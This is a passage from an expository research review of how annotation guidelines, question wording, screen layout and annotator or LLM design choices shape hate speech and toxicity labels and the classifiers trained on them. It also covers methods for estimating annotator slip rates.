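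A developer can leave intent out of the rule, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did. They also left out whether a claim is true, because an annotator can't determine either from the text. The precise rule above is a compromise in which annotators judge whether the writer visibly endorses the slur. They judge the words rather than the writer's mind, so the rule will sometimes give the wrong result. It allows a bigot's gleeful quotation if he adds "how awful", and it treats a victim's bitter joke that the man "had a point" as a violation.

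A developer can instead show annotators the thread and the author's history. Wang and colleagues warn that this may lower agreement, since people read the same context differently, and that it raises problems of privacy and fatigue. But annotators sometimes disagree because they lack context and fill it in for themselves, so more context could also raise agreement. The developer can find out which effect is larger by having annotators label one sample with the thread and another without it.

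### Revising the guideline

Nobody foresees every hard case, so developers test a guideline and rewrite it. OpenAI treated this as part of building its moderation system for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attribute the system's success to a chain of steps that includes designing the categories, writing the labelling instructions and checking the quality of the labels. A developer who changes a rule later has to relabel the data and retrain the model, so it is less work to find the faults in a pilot.

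In a pilot, several annotators label the same texts without conferring, and the developer measures how well they agree. If agreement is too low, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends rewriting the guideline over retraining the annotators. This makes sense because training helps only the people who attend it, while a clearer guideline also helps annotators who join later.

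The developer then has to find out why people disagreed, because different causes need different remedies. A gap in the rule calls for a new clause. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, found in meetings with its annotators after each of the first two batches that its definition of "gendered" content did not say what to do when someone insults a man with a slur for women. It classed such posts as gendered but in most cases not gender-based violence, since they don't directly target a minoritised gender. The annotators then relabelled earlier posts under the new definition.

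Rewriting the guideline does not help when an annotator is tired. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes an annotator whose labels became erratic towards the end of each set, which suggested overload more than a different reading of the guideline. The researchers left that person out of the final round.

Agreement on the label can also hide disagreement about the rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which annotators record which clauses of the guideline apply instead of choosing a label, and the researchers convert the clauses into labels afterwards. The task was to classify 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective under a guideline with 12 clauses. Two annotators used this method and two others labelled in the usual way.

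The pair of annotators who recorded which guideline clauses applied agreed somewhat less on the final labels than the pair who labelled in the usual way, with an alpha of 0.46 against 0.54 in the first batch and 0.58 against 0.62 in the second. Their agreement on which clauses applied was only 0.29 and 0.39. The other pair said they consulted the guideline mainly for hard sentences and otherwise relied on their own criteria. Recording clauses took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, against 60 for the usual method, so it is probably best kept for the pilot, where the developer can use it to find clauses that people read differently.

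Some disagreements remain after every rewrite of the guideline, and someone has to adjudicate them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample. They settled 21 of these by discussion, which also led them to refine the guideline, and left the other ten to a third annotator. They then applied the refined guideline to posts that Bluesky had moderated and to similar ones, and disagreed on another 283, all of which a third annotator decided. Adjudication settled 293 of the 314 disagreements, which were mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. It gives every post a label, but it makes the guideline clearer only if someone adds the reasons for the decisions to it.

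Annotators who have taken part in these discussions remember group decisions about particular posts that the guideline doesn't contain, so their agreement on the next batch partly reflects that memory. A fairer test is to have people who attended none of the meetings label a fresh sample using only the final text.

### Binocular labelling

Language models can take over part of this work. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), a language model labels texts under a guideline written for people. If it scores too low against reference labels, the researchers collect its errors, and a second model acts as the moderator who would normally lead the revision. This requires a set of texts whose correct labels are already known. Chakrabarti and colleagues had no such labels for their new policies, so they looked for ambiguity by comparing two wordings of the same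 policy. They call the method binocular labelling, and it works as follows:

1. The team drafts a policy by hand and asks a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to change the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning. They tidy the paraphrase by hand.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4 and accepts written policies, labels the same texts under each wording.
3. The team sets aside every text that received the same label twice. They read only the mismatches and choose the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
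4. Using what they learned from the mismatches and from SafetyKit's explanations of its labels, they clarify the original policy and add the edge cases it missed.
5. They paraphrase the new version and repeat the process until F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9. People then review the remaining discrepancies and fix the final labels.

F1 here measures agreement between two sets of labels, treating one set as correct. Suppose SafetyKit labels 1,000 posts under two wordings of a policy and flags 100 under each, 90 of them the same. Precision and recall are both 90%, so F1 is 0.90, and the team has to read only the 20 posts whose labels differ instead of all 1,000. These mismatches are informative because rewording the policy should not change the label. If a post counts as a violation when the policy forbids "attacking" a group but not when it forbids "assailing" one, the policy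 probably doesn't explain what an attack is.

This F1 measures how consistently one labelling system responds to two wordings, not how well people agree. Chakrabarti and colleagues nevertheless define a deterministic policy as one that independent readers apply alike, and set the same 0.9 as the standard for human annotators. A system can label consistently where people would disagree. If a draft doesn't mention quoted slurs, for example, GPT-4 may flag the bus comment under both wordings. Because the labels match, nobody on the team reads the comment, and the gap stays in the policy until two human annotators resolve it differently. A mismatch can also mislead if the paraphrase has changed the meaning.

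Simulated annotators have a similar weakness. Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, gave one language model ten demographic profiles and had each "annotator" judge 10,000 passages for signs of abuse. The annotators agreed much more when given a list of concrete things to look for than when asked to imagine having suffered abuse. That fits Röttger's result, but ten profiles of one model are likely to fill gaps in an instruction in the same way, and Heineking leaves testing the effect with people to future work. Binocular labelling is an inexpensive way to improve a draft before people test it. Their test should include posts on which the two wordings agreed, because binocular labelling doesn't cover those.

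### Agreement bought by narrowing the rule

One possible objection is that all these methods reward a developer for leaving out whatever people disagree about. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded intent and truth, and their example of a clear hate speech policy covers only calls for violence against listed groups. Narrowing seems to have raised agreement in the study of enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. Alpha for a two-way label rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds of revision, with the sharpest rise after the researchers restricted which implicit content counted. The annotators had also had more practice by then, so the restriction may not account for all of that rise.

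A broad category can have a similar effect. Korre also had crowd workers relabel texts from existing datasets under five definitions. Agreement stayed below 0.5, but it varied least between batches for "toxic" and for a catch-all category for anything hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive. Korre warns against treating this steadiness as an advantage, because annotators may be missing finer distinctions.

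The objection is serious when the label is supposed to measure something that exists independently of the rule. A researcher who wants to know how much hate speech a platform hosts but counts only calls for violence will get a reliable number that is much too low. The objection is weaker when a platform is writing its own policy, because the narrow rule is then a decision about what to remove, and users can contest the rule if the platform publishes it. The platform misleads users only if it enforces a ban on calls for violence and reports the result as the amount of hate speech.

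Annotators can also reach high agreement without giving almost every post the same label. Röttger's annotators all labelled the same disputed posts, and with the detailed guideline the rarer answer still made up about 17% of the labels. The experiment did not test whether the guideline captured what anyone else means by hate.

A developer can check whether revisions have narrowed a rule harmfully by keeping a fixed sample of posts from before the first revision and relabelling it after each revision. The developer should then read the posts whose label changed from "violation" to "allowed", preferably with members of the groups that the rule protects. If those posts include coded insults, the developer should change the rule to cover them again, even if labellers then agree less often.

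## How the question put to annotators changes the labels and the model

After finishing the guideline, the developer still has to write the question for annotators and design the screen on which they answer it. Suppose a forum bans any comment that uses obscene language. The developer could show annotators the bus comment and ask whether it uses obscene language, or also show them the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Both questions should get the same answer, since any obscene language breaks the rule. In practice people answer them differently, so the choice of question changes what a classifier trained on their answers learns.

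### Asking about features or about the rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the two questions in four settings, three with photographs and one with comments from Civil Comments. For each setting, they wrote a short code banning anything with at least one of three features.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Extra violations implied by feature labels |
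|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

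Each setting had 2,000 objects. One group of crowd workers answered yes or no for each of three features without seeing the code. The researchers then turned these answers into feature labels by applying the code themselves, counting a violation whenever a worker had answered yes to any of the three. A second group produced violation labels. They read the code, decided whether the object broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. Twenty people from each group labelled each object, and nobody worked in both groups for the same setting.

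Feature labels implied more violations than direct judgements did in all four settings. Combining several answers into one label could produce part of that gap. If a worker wrongly ticks each absent feature one time in ten, she will tick at least one of three on 27% of harmless objects (1 − 0.9³), while someone who gives a single verdict has only one chance to be wrong. But the group that judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so combining answers can't explain the whole gap.

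The two groups differed most on objects that people found hard to judge. Separate tests on each object found a significant difference for 37.8% of meals, and for 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the feature answers disagreed with the majority. They found one for only 3.5% of comments. Tests at the 5% level can flag that many by chance, so the evidence of a difference on comments is the average gap between the groups, and these data can't show which comments caused it. The researchers chose objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the average gap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where most posts are plainly harmless.

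Balagopalan and colleagues call their feature labels "descriptive", but Röttger uses that word for annotators' own opinions. Balagopalan and colleagues mean that the annotator reports what is in the object without judging whether it breaks a rule. They therefore count both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, even the prescriptive one, because Röttger's annotators judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a rule. So a developer who follows all of Röttger's advice and writes a detailed guideline can still end up collecting feature labels.

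### Why people find fewer violations when they judge the rule

Knowing what the labels were for might have changed how people who read the code saw the features. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not show much for a nightclub. The researchers therefore asked a third group the feature questions with a hint about the purpose, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. The hint made no significant difference to the labels for meals and dogs, and in all four settings this group's labels still differed from the violation labels. For comments, where the hint was that they should be "respectful", the share with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%, perhaps because "respectful" set a higher standard than the code did.

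The researchers also tested whether the word "violation" put people off by asking instead whether an object complied with the code. The answers did not change significantly.

The order of the questions might also have mattered. In an older experiment, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated how likely he was to have committed the act, and other studies have found that people adjust their view of the facts to suit a verdict they are forming. Balagopalan's second group gave the verdict first and the features afterwards. Reversing the order on a sample of the objects made no significant difference to the verdicts. The wording and order checks each used only part of the data, so they might have missed small effects, but they probably would have detected an effect of 15 or 20 points.

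The explanation that the researchers propose is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Someone who wrongly calls a skirt short has only misdescribed it, but someone who wrongly reports a violation may harm the person wearing it. A little decision theory shows how this would work. Suppose an annotator thinks the skirt is short with probability *p*, that a wrong accusation costs *a*, and that a missed violation costs *m*. She should report a violation only if the expected cost of staying silent is higher than that of speaking up:

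*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means *p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, an annotator needs to be more than 50% sure to answer "yes". If a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a miss, she needs to be 67% sure to say that an outfit breaks the dress code. An annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt is short will then say that it is short and also that the outfit doesn't break the dress code, without contradicting herself.

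This explanation fits the direction of the gap and its concentration on close calls, but it fits the differences between settings less well. The gap was widest for school meals and dogs, where an annotator who judges wrongly accuses nobody directly, and narrower for clothing and comments, where there is an obvious person to accuse. Vague features may be part of the reason, since people can easily disagree about what counts as a "significant amount" of fried food. The researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis and did not vary how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. To test it directly, researchers could tell some annotators that a "yes" leads to a warning and others that it leads to a ban, then check whether the second group says yes less often.

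If close calls cause most of the gap, a more precise guideline should narrow it. For example, a dress code that defines a short skirt as one that ends above the knee leaves annotators fewer close calls in which to give the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has tested this with a guideline as detailed as Röttger's.

### What a model learns from feature labels

The researchers then trained separate models on the two kinds of labels and tested them against violation labels for held-out objects. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. In every setting, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms, flagging objects that people who judged the rule would have let pass.

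The researchers found that using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing 50 to 95% of the training and validation data. The comparison with removed data makes the loss seem larger than it is, because both models had already learned from large general datasets, and ALBERT from Civil Comments itself, so they probably needed few new examples. Comparing the labels' effect with that of a better model is more useful to a developer. On the comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT improved accuracy by 2.1% when both learned from feature labels, while keeping ALBERT and switching to violation labels improved it by 5.5%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, though, and the loss on them was not statistically significant in some tests.

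All these figures depend on taking the violation labels as correct. A developer who wants the code applied to the letter could argue that the lenient annotators made the errors, because they excused objects that had a banned feature. Balagopalan and colleagues answer that an automated system should reproduce people's judgements, and that people seldom judge in two separate steps. Juries, for example, usually announce a verdict without first reporting which facts they found. The researchers leave open which procedure is better when the facts are ambiguous.

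A platform can reasonably choose either standard. It makes a mistake if it collects feature labels for their low cost or availability and then uses them to enforce a rule, since its users will face a stricter standard than its human moderators would apply. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of Perspective, whose annotators never saw the rules that publishers enforced with its scores. However, a developer can reuse feature labels when the rule changes. A sensible compromise is to train on them and then use a smaller set of violation labels to adjust the model or at least its threshold.

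### Screen layout and order

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a questionnaire change the answers. People respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising than when asked whether it should "allow" it, and answers about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than answers about facts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layout of a labelling task similarly affects the labels, and whether those effects carry over into a model trained on them.

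The researchers took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection, deliberately including many that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and recruited 917 people in the United States to label them for hate speech and offensive language. After everyone had read the same tutorial, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three answers per tweet in each layout.

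| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

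The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them look harder for a difference. The tutorial may also have contributed, because it defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", and then told annotators that some tweets contain both. An annotator who saw both boxes together and remembered the definition would tick only one.

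The order of the questions had a smaller effect. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they gave each label less often on the second pass than other annotators did on the first, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were tired or bored by then, but did not test this. They also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which order mattered more. Annotators in that experiment found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. Both studies show that order can matter, but they give a developer little idea of how large an effect to expect.

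The order in which annotators see the tweets can also affect the labels. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that the previous item affects the next label, sometimes pushing it in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one. For example, a mildly rude tweet may look harmless after a death threat. Showing each annotator the tweets in a different random order keeps the effect from distorting the labels of the same tweets every time, though it does not remove the effect.

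Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on the labels from each layout, ten times with different random starting points. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive labels and its accuracy on negative labels. Balanced accuracy on test labels pooled from all layouts ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models also disagreed about individual tweets, with Krippendorff's alpha between their predictions ranging from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech.

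The models showed no advantage on test labels from the layout that produced their training data. This casts doubt on the claim that models learn the layout, because they should have done best on those labels if each layout had taught its own version of hate speech. The layout used for the test labels often affected scores more than the layout used for the training labels. For example, models generally scored best on hate speech when the test labels came from the single screen, whichever layout had supplied their training labels.

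Part of the explanation may be that the layouts mainly changed how readily people said yes, and not which tweets they considered worst. Chance also played a large part in the labels, because with only three answers per tweet, two groups using the same layout would often have reached different majorities. The experiment did not include two such groups for comparison. For hate speech, alpha between the majority labels from different layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60, well below the agreement between the models trained on them. The models would be expected to agree more than the labels if each one averaged out much of the chance variation between annotators. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that layout changes the labels and a model's measured score, and weaker evidence that it changes what the model learns.

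### Examples that annotators copy

Developers sometimes ask annotators to write texts as well as label them, for instance to obtain test cases for a rare violation. The examples in the instructions can then shape the whole dataset. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets in which crowd workers had written questions about language and common sense. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern. In one task about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 88% of the collected questions.

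Some of that similarity comes from the task, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To separate the effect of the task from that of the examples, the researchers had ten participants write questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a task about identifying people and things in a text, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of the questions written with examples and 8% of those written without.

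Models trained only on questions that followed the pattern did worse on other questions. On average, the smaller model, T5-base, scored 24.5% lower on questions without the pattern, and T5-large scored 8.3% lower. Training on the full data reduced these gaps to 7.1% and 2.6%. A test set with the same pattern would hide most of this weakness.

Annotators who only label posts cannot change the posts' wording, so Parmar and colleagues did not show that examples in a moderation guideline bias the labels. But if every example of hate speech in a guideline contains a slur, annotators may start looking for slurs. Language models that label data often receive examples too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a set of models that score other models' answers, gave its model annotators most of the guideline written for people and up to eight worked examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend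 giving each annotator a different random sample of examples from a varied pool. In a guideline, the borderline cases should probably be the same for every annotator, while the more ordinary examples can vary.

### Telling annotators about the writer

An annotator who sees only the text may misread a dialect she doesn't speak. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets in African American English were much more likely than others to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" in two widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on the data learned the same association. One mislabelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. It was trained on the collection that Kern later had relabelled.

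To see whether more information would help, the researchers asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets under three conditions and collected five answers per tweet in each condition. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, estimated from its words by a statistical model, and read that dialect can indicate the writer's race. Instructions encouraged a third group to think directly about the writer's likely race. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

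| What annotators received | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The tweet and a prompt about the writer's race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. When people had no information about the writer, they said yes about 16 points more often if the question was about "anyone" than if it was about "you". The two versions of Perspective's question differed in a similar way.

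Sap and colleagues present the extra information as a way to reduce bias. It probably does reduce bias for greetings and everyday remarks that speakers of the dialect understand as harmless. But a fall in "offensive" labels does not show that the new labels are more accurate, because the study had no independent standard to compare them with. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have said no to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also did not report whether a classifier trained on the new labels would treat the dialect more fairly.

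Whether to show annotators a writer's likely dialect or race should depend on the rule. If the rule exempts people who reclaim a slur for their own group, annotators need some evidence about the writer. A dialect estimate is poor evidence of race, though, because many African Americans do not write in African American English and some other people do. If the rule bans the word whoever uses it, the writer's likely race is irrelevant, and showing it could lead annotators to apply the rule unevenly. A note explaining an unfamiliar phrase is useful under either rule and does not require a guess about the writer.

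### Current language models as annotators and learners

BERT, ALBERT and T5 are old models, and newer language models now do much of the labelling themselves. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the layout of the task also affects their labels. It uses the same 3,000 tweets as Kern and colleagues' earlier study and seven language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. The study varied whether the model labelled hate speech and offensive language together or separately and in which order, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence. This gave 12 designs, each run three times.

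Repeated runs of the same model with the same design agreed closely, with a median κ of 0.91. The median fell to 0.76 when the same model labelled the same tweets under different designs. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A researcher who used one combination and considered only sampling error would report a margin of error of about ±1.7 points. Reiter and colleagues calculate that the margin should be about ±17.7 points once it includes the choice of model and design.

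People's labels of the same tweets varied less than the models' did. Among designs that did not ask for confidence, the models' share of hate speech labels varied 1.9 times as much as people's share had varied between layouts, although the designs and layouts were not identical. The effect of a change on people also did not reliably predict whether it would raise or lower the models' rates. Judging both categories together lowered people's rate of offensive language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

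A model's stated confidence matched how often it repeated its own labels much better than how often it agreed with people. A developer who discards low-confidence labels may therefore keep labels that the model repeats reliably but people would reject. Asking the model to state its confidence also raised the rate of offensive language labels by 2.3 points.

Nobody seems to have put Balagopalan's two questions to current models. The closest experiment is in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). It asked six language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether an AI assistant's answers broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The models judged the rules both in separate prompts and all together in one prompt. In one of the 500 conversations, the assistant told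 a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

With all 57 rules, the verdict on the set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 40 to 80% of conversations, nearly always because the model was more lenient when judging the set. Some of this is again because false alarms accumulate across separate questions. If a model wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, 57 independent questions will produce at least one false alarm in 44% of harmless conversations. But when the researchers made the models record a verdict on every rule within the single prompt, the models also found most rules broken less often than they did in separate prompts.

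As in Balagopalan's study, asking about the parts led to more violations than asking about the whole. The cause may be different, because both of Liao and colleagues' questions were about violations, so a reluctance to accuse someone cannot explain the difference between them. Either way, a developer who asks about each rule separately will get a stricter classifier than one who asks for a single verdict.

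Wording affects models too. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that changes to models' general instructions and to the wording of the answer scale significantly altered their judgements about whether someone had broken a rule. The rule's text and purpose still influenced the answers in every version, so the models were not reacting only to the format.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 language models rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard English, and that all 19 rated them as less professional. It is still unclear whether telling a model the writer's dialect would help, as it seemed to with people. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) comes closest to testing this, but it changed the identity of the imagined annotator instead. Asking a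 model to answer as a Black person shifted its toxicity labels only slightly, although in some cases it seemed to make the model recognise a reclaimed slur.

There is less evidence about training current models. Reiter and colleagues did not train any classifiers on their labels. Liao and colleagues trained one model, Gemma 4 31B, rewarding it when its verdict on the full set of rules matched the verdict implied by its earlier answers to separate questions. On conversations it had not seen, the mismatch fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of its answers on individual rules. A current model can therefore learn the standard of whichever question produced its training signal, at least when that signal comes from its own answers.

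In theory, Balagopalan's result should also hold for better models. The problem was in the labels the classifiers learned from, which contained too many violations, and a stronger model would reproduce those labels more faithfully. With the word patterns that Parmar and colleagues studied, by contrast, the model fails to generalise beyond its training examples, and larger models already had less of this problem in 2022.

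### Checks before collecting labels at scale

A team should first write down the decision the classifier will make, then ask annotators about exactly that decision. If the classifier will remove posts under a rule, the annotators should see the rule and judge whether the post breaks it. If the team also wants feature labels, it can ask for them afterwards on the same screen, as with Balagopalan's second group.

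If the team has feature labels or plans to buy some, it can measure the gap on a small sample. Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $23,800 for roughly 480,000 answers, or five cents each. At that price, collecting ten answers to each of the two questions for 200 posts would cost about $200. The difference between the two rates would have a standard error of around 1.5 points if the answers were independent, and somewhat more in practice because each annotator answers many times. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as the one found for meals, and probably one of eight points.

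The same pilot can compare two screen layouts if the team assigns annotators to them at random. It should also give one layout to two separate groups, which Kern and colleagues did not do. If those two groups differ by three points, a three-point difference between layouts is not evidence that the layout affects the labels. Where no layout is clearly better, Kern and colleagues suggest using several, so that the biases of one layout don't affect the whole dataset. Either way, the team should vary the order of the posts and of the answer buttons between annotators.

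Very small trials are enough to find faults in the annotation form. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, ran three trials with five annotators each. The researchers simplified the instructions, gave each person fewer items, set a minimum length for explanations, and added a warning for contradictory answers. They also showed annotators an AI-written analysis, but only after each person had submitted a judgement, which they could then revise. Annotators who see a model's suggested label first may repeat it instead of forming their own judgement.

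When language models do the labelling, Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same texts, and repeating the comparison for every model under consideration. Running one prompt several times is not enough, because the models in their study gave consistent labels when a design was repeated, even though different designs gave very different results. The team should then have people read the posts whose labels changed between designs. It should also record the model version, full prompt, number of posts per prompt and date, because a later change to any of these can shift the labels.

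Before paying for the full dataset, the team can train a small model on the pilot labels from each version of the question and compare the predictions. A few hundred posts may be too few to show a difference, since Balagopalan and colleagues got noisy results for comments even with 2,000. The team needs to test every model on the same set, labelled using the question the classifier will answer in use. If each model is tested only on labels from its own version of the question, a model that flags too much can still get a good score.

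## Estimating how well a subjective label can be learned

Annotators can disagree on a clearly worded question when it asks for their own opinion. In the earlier example, four of the ten annotators called the bus comment toxic, and all four may have answered sincerely. Any decision about whether the comment stays up will go against either those four or the other six, so a classifier's decision can match the opinions of at most 60% of these annotators, however much data it is trained on.

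The same limit applies to a whole dataset. If one comment divides annotators 90 to 10, another 60 to 40 and a third evenly, the best set of decisions satisfies 67% of annotators on average. Even a model that predicted all three splits exactly could not raise this figure, because the site would still have to keep or remove each comment. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates the limit by calculating how many individual annotators would agree with an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's label.

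### Opinions, slips and shared mistakes

One of the four annotators may have clicked the wrong button, and another might have answered differently on a calmer day. Gordon and colleagues therefore define an annotator's primary label as the one she would give most often if she labelled the same comment many times, attentively and without remembering her earlier answers. Any other answer from her is a slip. Two annotators with different primary labels have a stable disagreement, and no single decision can satisfy both.

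Random labelling errors do little lasting harm to training. If everyone agrees about every comment but each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, toxic comments are labelled "toxic" 90% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time, so a model trained on enough of both can still tell them apart. But if the test labels contain the same errors, a perfect model will appear to be wrong on 10% of comments, however large the test set is.

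Collecting more labels does not average out systematic bias. If annotators regularly mistake a harmless phrase in African American English for an insult, as they seem to have done in the datasets that Sap and colleagues examined, each new batch of labels repeats the mistake. The model learns the mistake as part of what "offensive" means, and a bigger dataset makes it more confident in that mistake.

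In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested whether a small set of better labels can correct a bias learned from a large set of worse ones. They kept the human labels on 46,232 comments from Civil Comments and used toxicity models, which tend to exaggerate human annotators' biases about identity groups, to label another 878,620. They then trained BERT in several ways, some of which ended with training on the human labels alone.

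That last round gave the best ROC AUC, 94.9%, against 94.3% or less for the simplest methods, but it barely changed the bias. When only one of two non-toxic comments mentioned an identity group, every model scored that comment as more toxic about 68% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. Even the model trained only on human labels was hardly better, which suggests that much of the bias was already in those labels. The experiment used artificial labels, so it can't show how much bias a cheaper group of human annotators would have added.

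Asking annotators the same question twice reveals slips but not biases, because someone who misunderstands a phrase will probably misunderstand it again. Hate speech researchers have seldom done this. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier hate speech study that had checked annotators against themselves, and argues that the check is most useful when annotators are expected to disagree with each other. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), a research team of five labelled toxic posts and was 86% to 91% self-consistent on average, depending on the labelling scheme. The researchers drew no statistical conclusions because the team was so small.

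Annotators may also change an answer because their understanding of the task has changed. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later scored 250 texts again. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old scores, but the two annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68. Independent mistakes would not explain this. The two had probably moved towards a shared understanding of the task, in which case their first scores reflected a different standard.

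### From self-contradiction to a slip rate

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is a slip and *r* the share of repeated questions on which annotators contradict themselves. On a yes-or-no question, an annotator contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers is a slip. If slips are independent, this gives:

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

If annotators contradict themselves 18% of the time, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8 and *p* is 10%. The slip rate is a little more than half the contradiction rate because annotators occasionally slip both times they label an item, which makes them look consistent.

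The next step removes the slips from the vote. If a share *q* of annotators really considers a comment toxic, the observed share of "toxic" votes consists of those who think so and answer correctly, *q*(1 − *p*), plus those who disagree but slip, (1 − *q*)*p*. Solving for *q* gives:

corrected share = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

With *p* at 10%, an observed split of 70 to 30 becomes 75 to 25, because (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.75. If 75 of 100 annotators really find the comment toxic, about 7.5 of them vote no by mistake and about 2.5 of the other 25 vote yes by mistake, which leaves 70 "toxic" votes. The best single decision therefore satisfies 75% of the annotators, rather than the 70% in the raw vote.

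Annotators contradict themselves more often on borderline comments, so a single slip rate for the whole dataset would be too high for easy comments and too low for hard ones. Gordon and colleagues therefore group comments by how their votes split and estimate *p* within each group. In Jigsaw's toxicity data, which contain 100,696 repeated labels, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators had called toxic. This gives a *p* of 17.6%, which corrects a 60–40 vote to about 65–35. They then draw ten or so labels per comment from the corrected shares and score the classifier against each one, using accuracy, ROC AUC or any other standard measure.

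Many datasets contain no repeated labels. For these, the researchers use a method from recommender systems to predict an annotator's label from the labels of people who usually agree with her, and they treat the prediction errors as her mistakes. This works when groups of annotators share opinions, but it fails for an annotator with firm but unusual views because it counts her opinions as mistakes.

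### The limit for toxicity and other labels

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to three contested tasks and two classic ones. The oracle classifier scores perfectly on all five when tested against majority labels. The table shows its scores against individual annotators, before and after the correction for slips.

| Task | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
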